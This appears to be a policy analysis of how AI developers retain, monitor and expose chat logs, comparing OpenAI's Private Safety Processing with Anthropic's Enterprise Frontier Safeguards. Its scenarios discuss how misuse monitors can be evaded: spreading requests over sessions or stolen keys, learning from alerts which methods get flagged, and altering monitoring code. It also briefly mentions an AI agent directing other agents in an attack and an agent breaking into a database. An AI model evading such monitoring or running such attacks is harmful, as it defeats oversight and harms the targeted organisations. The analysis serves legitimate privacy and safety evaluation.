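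### How often are the reports wrong?

OpenAI hasn't published how many conversations its reviewers read for each referral to the police, or how often the police found no danger. The two public cases can't supply these figures, because reporters learn of a referral mainly when somebody has been arrested. OpenAI has promised data in its community safety report, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to any particular metric.

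This is also hard to measure. If the police visit a man and no attack follows, either the visit prevented one or there was never going to be one. The Brazilian case would be difficult to classify either way today. A more modest table would still be useful if it showed how many referrals led the police to find no threat, and how many led to medical help, an arrest or a conviction. OpenAI would need the police to report back, and some forces won't, but it could at least publish how many referrals it never heard back about.

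A case at Google shows how a mistaken report can harm a user. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2022 on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor at a nurse's request. Google's software flagged the image as child abuse, a human reviewer agreed, and Google reported him. The police obtained warrants for his Google account, including his searches, location history, messages and photographs, and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore his account.

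Human review did not prevent this error, perhaps because the reviewer saw the picture without its context. Because of one flagged image, the police gained access to years of records that Google was holding for other reasons. If a chatbot company made the same kind of mistake, the police could ask a judge for the user's whole chat history, which might include conversations about his health, his marriage and his employer.

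### Leaks and thefts

The clearest known exposure of conversation text involved DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat messages in plain text and secret keys for the company's systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported the problem. It isn't known whether anyone else had copied the data first.

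In a smaller accident at OpenAI in March 2023, a bug in open-source software let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and in some cases possibly the first message of a new one. The same bug may have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline to fix it.

In November 2025 an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, a company OpenAI had hired to analyse how people used its website for API customers. The stolen file contained names, email addresses, approximate locations and account IDs, but no conversations. A criminal could use these details to write a convincing fake message from OpenAI.

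DeepSeek lost control of its data because it left a database unprotected, and OpenAI because of a software bug and a supplier with weak security. None of the three incidents happened because an employee opened data they weren't allowed to see, so strict rules about who may read a log would have made no difference.

### Would deleting sooner have helped?

A shorter retention period reduces the number of deleted chats a developer holds when a court orders it to preserve them, but not the number that accumulate afterwards. It would therefore have had a limited effect under the New York Times order. OpenAI removes a deleted chat within 30 days, so when the order arrived on 13 May 2025, the company still had chats that users had deleted since about 13 April. The order then stopped the deletions for another 136 days, which left OpenAI with roughly 166 days' worth of deleted chats. If OpenAI had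 been removing them after three days, it would have had about 139 days' worth.

A collection limit protected customers much better, since the judge left ZDR customers out of the order. But the judge could conceivably have ordered OpenAI to start recording their traffic, although courts are usually more willing to make a company keep records than create them.

The 20 million conversations, by contrast, came from users' saved ChatGPT history, so a deadline for deleting abuse logs would not have affected them, though an expiry date on the history itself might have. If OpenAI had deleted old chats after 18 months, as Google does by default for Gemini, the chats from most of the two-year period sampled would have been gone by November 2025. But a company that is being sued has to stop deleting evidence it knows to be relevant, and the Times had sued in 2023, so OpenAI might well have had to suspend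 the expiry.

For police requests, the benefit of deletion depends on how old the conversations are. Police with a warrant today can't obtain a chat that the developer erased last year. Deletion affects referrals much less, because the developer makes them while the conversations are recent and usually keeps flagged text for longer. A 30-day limit applied to everything would have removed about half of the Brazilian farmer's messages by the time of his arrest, which might have made him look less dangerous or just harder to understand.

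If OpenAI had erased flagged text after 30 days, the messages from the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account would have been gone by the end of summer 2025. The families could not have used them to learn what ChatGPT said to the shooter, and OpenAI could not have used them to defend itself. The limit would have changed nothing in June 2025, when OpenAI had the conversations available to review.

Wiz reported on 29 January that DeepSeek's exposed logs went back to 6 January. The messages were therefore at most about three weeks old, so a 30-day retention limit would have protected nobody, but a three-day limit would have removed most of them.

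Limiting how long conversations are kept would not have reduced the Mixpanel theft, because the stolen file held details of the people who managed the accounts. Even a hospital with zero data retention (ZDR) could have been in the file, since ZDR covers prompts and answers but not those account details.

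## Can misuse be detected while the customer holds the logs?

A developer that doesn't hold a conversation can't lose it to a thief or hand it to a court. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each built a system that leaves stored conversations with the business customer while software searches them for misuse. Both came out of a dispute over whether businesses could still have zero data retention (ZDR) on the most capable models.

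### From June to December 2026

On 9 June Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. The first two were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in hacking and biology. The new rule required every prompt and answer to be kept for 30 days, even when customers used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Organisations could keep ZDR for older models.

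Anthropic wanted to detect attacks spread over many requests, such as state espionage and data extortion. In a risk report that Channel Insider quotes, the company predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

To make up for the lost collection limit, Anthropic offered use limits. It would not train on the text without the customer's permission, and it would restrict and log its reviewers' access. Many customers in regulated industries still found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic later explained that businesses may have to notify all their own customers and update their contracts if they let another company store their data. Some businesses also work under rules about who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, and those rules might not allow Anthropic's reviewers to see the material at all, however careful they are.

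OpenAI said on 19 August that it believed it could serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It was testing Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system for doing this, with early customers. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that detecting misuse required looking across conversations, but disagreed about who should hold the text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thought Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer.

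That difference lasted less than two weeks, until Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. EFS also lets the customer hold the text. Anthropic must have begun work on it before OpenAI's preview, even though the timing makes it look like a hurried answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported that eight members of a security group for large American banks had spent months working on the problem with Anthropic.

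Both systems are now in use, though neither is open to everyone. OpenAI began rolling out PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consulting firm Convective. EFS followed on 23 November, when Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. EFS is in public beta for eligible organisations that use Anthropic's own platform or Amazon's or Google's cloud, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come.

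While customers waited for EFS, Anthropic gave eligible ones ZDR on the Fable models after all. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this mainly to customers' internal business applications. The concession weakens the argument Anthropic made in June. If detection across conversations were essential for every customer, Anthropic could hardly have gone without it for months on the same models. It could still be essential for customers Anthropic hasn't vetted and for products open to the public.

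### How Private Safety Processing works

Live classifiers first screen each prompt, as they do under ordinary ZDR. According to Convective, which draws on OpenAI's implementation guide, PSP creates a record in two cases: when a classifier refers an interaction for further examination, and when a sampling policy selects it.

The system encrypts the selected prompt and answer, then writes them to storage that the customer rents from Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set the storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and the record's location, but no copy of the text.

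Customers can also turn on customer-managed keys, which are encryption keys that they control. OpenAI's key then can't decrypt a record on its own. The monitoring software still has to read the record, so customers must let it use their key too. They can also cut off the software's access.

Automated software examines related interactions together. If it finds signs of misuse, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert, which its staff can use to decide whether to act against the account. The staff can't open the conversations, even flagged ones. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it with the records in its own storage. If the customer thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can appeal and choose to share the relevant conversations.

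Appeals may be difficult for the customers who most need confidentiality. Suppose a law firm asks a model to analyse malware that a client found on its network, and OpenAI restricts the firm's account. OpenAI can't see that the work was legitimate, and the firm may have a duty not to show the client's papers to anyone. The firm might have to either stop using the model or disclose its client's confidential information.

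### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS appears to need a larger store of conversations than PSP. PSP records the interactions that a classifier or the sampling policy selects, whereas Anthropic describes software that analyses "a rolling window of traffic", a recent period that moves forward as new conversations arrive. The software looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a customer's credentials.

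Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies of conversation text once it has moved to the customer's storage. The customer encrypts the text with its own keys, sets the access rules and logs who opens it. On the provider's side, only automated monitoring systems can read the text, and the provider may not use it to train models or classifiers.

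On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company rather than Anthropic runs the safeguards, and the text stays in that company's environment.

When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect the report from its own storage or through an API, and add it to the software the team already uses to track security alerts. The team then reads the underlying conversations and decides what happened, without review by Anthropic's staff.

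Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. A company could choose automated review and still have Anthropic store the text, so a bank that learns its supplier "uses EFS" can't tell from that alone where its text is stored.

The ban on training classifiers protects customers but makes the detector harder to improve. Anthropic can't study the attacks that EFS catches unless a customer volunteers the evidence. It also can't count false alarms by reading flagged conversations. Only the customer's reviewers learn which alerts were mistaken, and if they don't report back, Anthropic might never find out, even if most of its alerts are wrong.

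### OpenAI's fallback tiers

OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for a customer's zero data retention (ZDR) after notifying the customer in writing. It has two other arrangements for customers affected by this.

Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, is milder than Safety Retention. It is an encrypted log that OpenAI's staff ordinarily can't read. According to the documentation for two of its interfaces, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged text, only if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

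| Arrangement | Conversations stored for monitoring | Where they are | Developer's staff who may read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ordinary ZDR | None | Nowhere | None |
| ZDR with PSP | Those a classifier refers, plus a sample | Customer's cloud storage | None |
| Private Retention | Flagged ones, plus a sample | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | None, unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Those flagged as potential violations | With OpenAI | Human reviewers |
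| Anthropic's 30-day rule | All | With Anthropic, or inside Amazon's or Google's cloud | A small group of approved reviewers |
| EFS with every option on | A rolling window of traffic | Customer's cloud storage | None |

OpenAI's exception for suspected child abuse images applies to all four of its arrangements.

Human access increases from ordinary ZDR to Safety Retention, but the amount of stored text doesn't increase with it. Safety Retention should store less text than Private Retention because it doesn't include a sample of unflagged requests. A customer who worries more about data theft than human review might reasonably prefer Safety Retention.

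OpenAI can also impose Private Retention more easily than Safety Retention. Its documentation requires a severe risk for Safety Retention but states no such condition for Private Retention. It sets no minimum notice period for either.

### A stolen key

Suppose a thief steals the key that an engineer at a bank uses to send requests to a model. Over nine days the thief opens 40 sessions. In one, the thief asks how a remote-access product handles expired passwords. In others, the thief asks for a script to sort a long list of logins and asks which events a common security tool records. The bank's own engineers ask similar questions every week, so the live classifiers block none of the thief's requests.

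Pogorelec describes a real operation of this kind from Anthropic's September threat report. It targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Under EFS, all 40 sessions would be in the bank's storage if the window were at least nine days long. The software could detect that the requests add up to an attack and that they don't fit the engineer's usual work. It would create a Safety Case, and an analyst at the bank would open the sessions, find that the engineer had been on holiday all week, and cancel the key. The bank could review this case better than Anthropic, because Anthropic wouldn't know that the engineer was on holiday.

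Under PSP, detection depends on how many sessions the system stores. If a classifier refers eight of the 40 sessions as slightly suspicious, the software may have enough to recognise the attack. If the classifier refers none, the software has only the sampled sessions to work with, and it needs at least two to detect a pattern. When the policy samples one session in 100, the chance of storing two or more of the 40 is only about 6%. Sampling one in ten raises the chance to about 92%, but the bank also has to store a tenth of its innocent traffic. OpenAI might do better by combining classifier scores from sessions whose text the system never stored.

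PSP may allow a faster response, though. OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, so it could block the key on a Friday evening when nobody at the bank is reading alerts. Anthropic's announcement describes flags going directly to the customer, in which case the thief might be able to keep using the key until Monday.

Both systems would have more difficulty detecting the misuse if the thief had stolen keys from five companies and used each for eight sessions. Each company would then hold a fifth of the evidence, encrypted with its own key. To connect the sessions, the software would have to carry some information from one customer's records to another's, which customers might not accept. With EFS, the evidence could also be divided between monitoring systems that Anthropic, Amazon and Google run separately.

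### When the customer is the wrongdoer

In the case of the stolen key, the bank and the developer both want to stop the thief. They would also both want to stop one of the bank's own AI agents from breaking into a database, which EFS can detect too. Their interests conflict if the customer is using the model to attack somebody else.

A security firm might test its clients' networks and secretly break into those of the clients' competitors. Under EFS, the Safety Case about the break-ins would go to the firm itself. Its managers could ignore the report and also learn from it which methods the detector flags. In its announcement, Anthropic writes that the customer's people "take it from there", but doesn't explain what it would do if they did nothing, or whether it would receive its own copy of the flag. Anthropic's live classifiers could still block individual requests, but the firm would be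 relying on requests that look innocent individually.

PSP is better suited to this case, because OpenAI receives a signal and can suspend the firm without its cooperation. But the firm would still control the evidence. It could appeal by sharing a few conversations that make its work look legitimate, or it could delete the records. OpenAI might notice the deletion, because its index lists the records that should exist, and could then close the account. The index wouldn't show whom the firm had attacked, though, so OpenAI couldn't use it to warn the victims.

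Under ordinary retention, a developer's reviewers could look for the targets' names in the log. With either new system, the developer would have to ask the suspect for the log or hope that the police obtained it before the suspect destroyed it.

Safety Retention is a poor way to investigate such a customer secretly. It allows OpenAI's staff to read flagged text, but OpenAI promises to notify the customer in advance, so the customer would know when to stop. The notice is fair to honest customers and might deter dishonest ones.

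Criminal firms are probably rare among the customers the developers approve. Anthropic checks each organisation's eligibility, and *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (EFS) says that filling in the application form doesn't guarantee access. A more common problem may arise with companies that build products on Claude and sell them to other businesses. Several such companies helped Anthropic design EFS. A software company that received an alert about one of its clients would know more about the client than Anthropic does, but it would also have a financial reason to believe an innocent explanation.

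Decisions about calling the police could also move to the customer. If a patient told a hospital's chatbot that he was going to kill his brother, and PSP raised an alert, OpenAI would see only a category and a severity. The hospital could read the conversation, and its staff might know the patient and judge the threat better than a stranger could. But they would have to check their alerts in time.

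### How can software read what staff cannot?

Monitoring software normally needs a conversation in readable form to judge it. Homomorphic encryption, which SealCall uses to compare encrypted lists of numbers, avoids this, but is still far too slow to run a large model on whole conversations.

In an ordinary system, the monitoring program sends a key service a request to decrypt a record. The service recognises the program's account and decrypts the record. The program then reads the text in the computer's memory and produces a verdict. If an employee makes the same request, the service rejects it. Software enforces this use limit, but employees write and maintain that software. An engineer might change the program to copy the conversation into its verdict, and an administrator might be able to read the text in the computer's memory.

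In confidential computing, the processor runs the program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read.

Remote attestation helps prevent the engineer from secretly altering the program, because it provides hardware proof of which program is running. When the program starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of its code and signs it with a key built into the chip. The customer's key service checks the signature and releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches that of an approved version. If the engineer had changed even one line of code, the fingerprint would be different and the program couldn't decrypt anything.

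Attestation would show a bank which program had read its logs, but the bank would still need to know what that program does. An approved program could put too much information in its alerts, so someone the bank trusts would have to inspect the code. The bank would also have to trust the chip's maker.

Updates make this harder because developers have to change their detectors as attackers find new methods, and each change produces a new fingerprint. If a bank spent three weeks inspecting every update, its detector would always be at least three weeks out of date, but if it approved updates automatically, attestation would give it little protection.

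OpenAI has people working on these methods. Tetali, who leads a team there that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues in a talk abstract, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that confidential computing and remote attestation can provide stronger guarantees than policy alone. The abstract also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Neither OpenAI's PSP announcement nor Anthropic's EFS announcement mentions attestation. Without it, customers have to trust the provider's account of which program is using their key.

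### What can outsiders check?

A customer that holds the logs can still check more than it could under an ordinary use limit. It can see which conversations the system stored, and it can record each time the provider's software uses its key. If the software normally opened 500 records a day and suddenly opened 50,000, the customer could ask why. It could also withdraw the key, though it would presumably then lose access to the model.

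The customer can't check what happens before a record reaches its storage. The model has to process every prompt in readable form, on machines that the developer or a cloud company runs. Accidental logging there would be as hard for the customer to notice as under ordinary ZDR. The customer also can't easily confirm that OpenAI receives only a category and a severity.

Gogia said in CBINEWS that the design was entirely feasible and that the difficulty was in verifying it. OpenAI has published a white paper on PSP, and Anthropic has one on its June retention rule. These papers explain how a system should work, but a customer needs independent tests to know whether it works that way.

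The public can check much less when customers hold the logs. A regulator might want to know how many alerts the systems raise, how many turn out to be right, and how many attacks they miss. The developer can count the first two if the reviewers work for it, but if hundreds of customers review their own alerts, nobody can add up the results unless the customers report them.

### Do the new systems remove the choice?

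Anthropic presents EFS as "the best of both worlds", with the privacy of ZDR and the safety of monitoring over time. That is mostly fair for a bank that mainly objects to Anthropic holding its papers. An order like the one in the New York Times case couldn't make a developer preserve text it doesn't have. Thieves would have to break into customers' storage one customer at a time, and a large bank probably protects its storage well, though a small company might not.

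But both systems still create records. The Stack pointed out that EFS requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. In "ZDR with PSP", zero retention applies only to OpenAI's own servers, because the text of some conversations now stays in the customer's storage for 30 days.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests asking where a company stores private data, how long it keeps them and what it does with them. Compared with Anthropic's June rule, PSP and EFS change where the data are stored and limit the developer's use of them more tightly, but they still have a retention period. PSP is partly a collection limit, because it leaves most unflagged conversations unrecorded if the sample is small. EFS relies almost entirely on use limits, which encryption helps to enforce.

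Some people may have less privacy under EFS than they had under ordinary ZDR. Suppose a nurse asks the model about her own depression at a hospital that stores none of its staff's prompts. If the hospital adopts EFS, it has to store such questions where its security team may be able to read them. Anthropic's promise that its own staff won't look doesn't restrict her employer, so her privacy depends on the hospital's rules and on employment law. She may not know that anything has changed. The change would matter much less at a hospital that already kept its own copies.

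### Who is left out?

Neither system covers consumers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that data settings stay the same on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, which never had ZDR. Anthropic offers EFS to organisations, and its consumer plans keep their usual retention terms. A small firm that doesn't qualify for EFS can use the Fable models only under the 30-day rule.

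Most consumers don't have a cloud account for storing encrypted logs, but software could solve that problem. Both designs also rely on an organisation that can investigate its own users, which is harder to replace. Alerts about her own account could help a consumer notice that somebody had stolen her password, but they would be useless for detecting misuse if she was planning a fraud herself.

Private Retention has less of this weakness because OpenAI holds the encrypted text and receives the signal. OpenAI could in principle monitor consumer chats in the same way. The woman who asked about tracking software on her phone would know that an automated system might flag her question, but that nobody at OpenAI would read it unless the law required it or she shared it in an appeal. But nobody at OpenAI could read a man's plan to kill his former girlfriend either, so OpenAI would probably insist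 on an exception for imminent threats.

Businesses that qualify may not keep their current terms. Anthropic can modify or withdraw its temporary ZDR, including in response to misuse, and it can add models to the list of those that require retention. That list grew from two models in June to six by 9 November. OpenAI can tell a ZDR customer in writing that a model is no longer eligible. A bank that had built its software around that model could refuse the new terms and stop sending prompts, but it might need months to replace the model.
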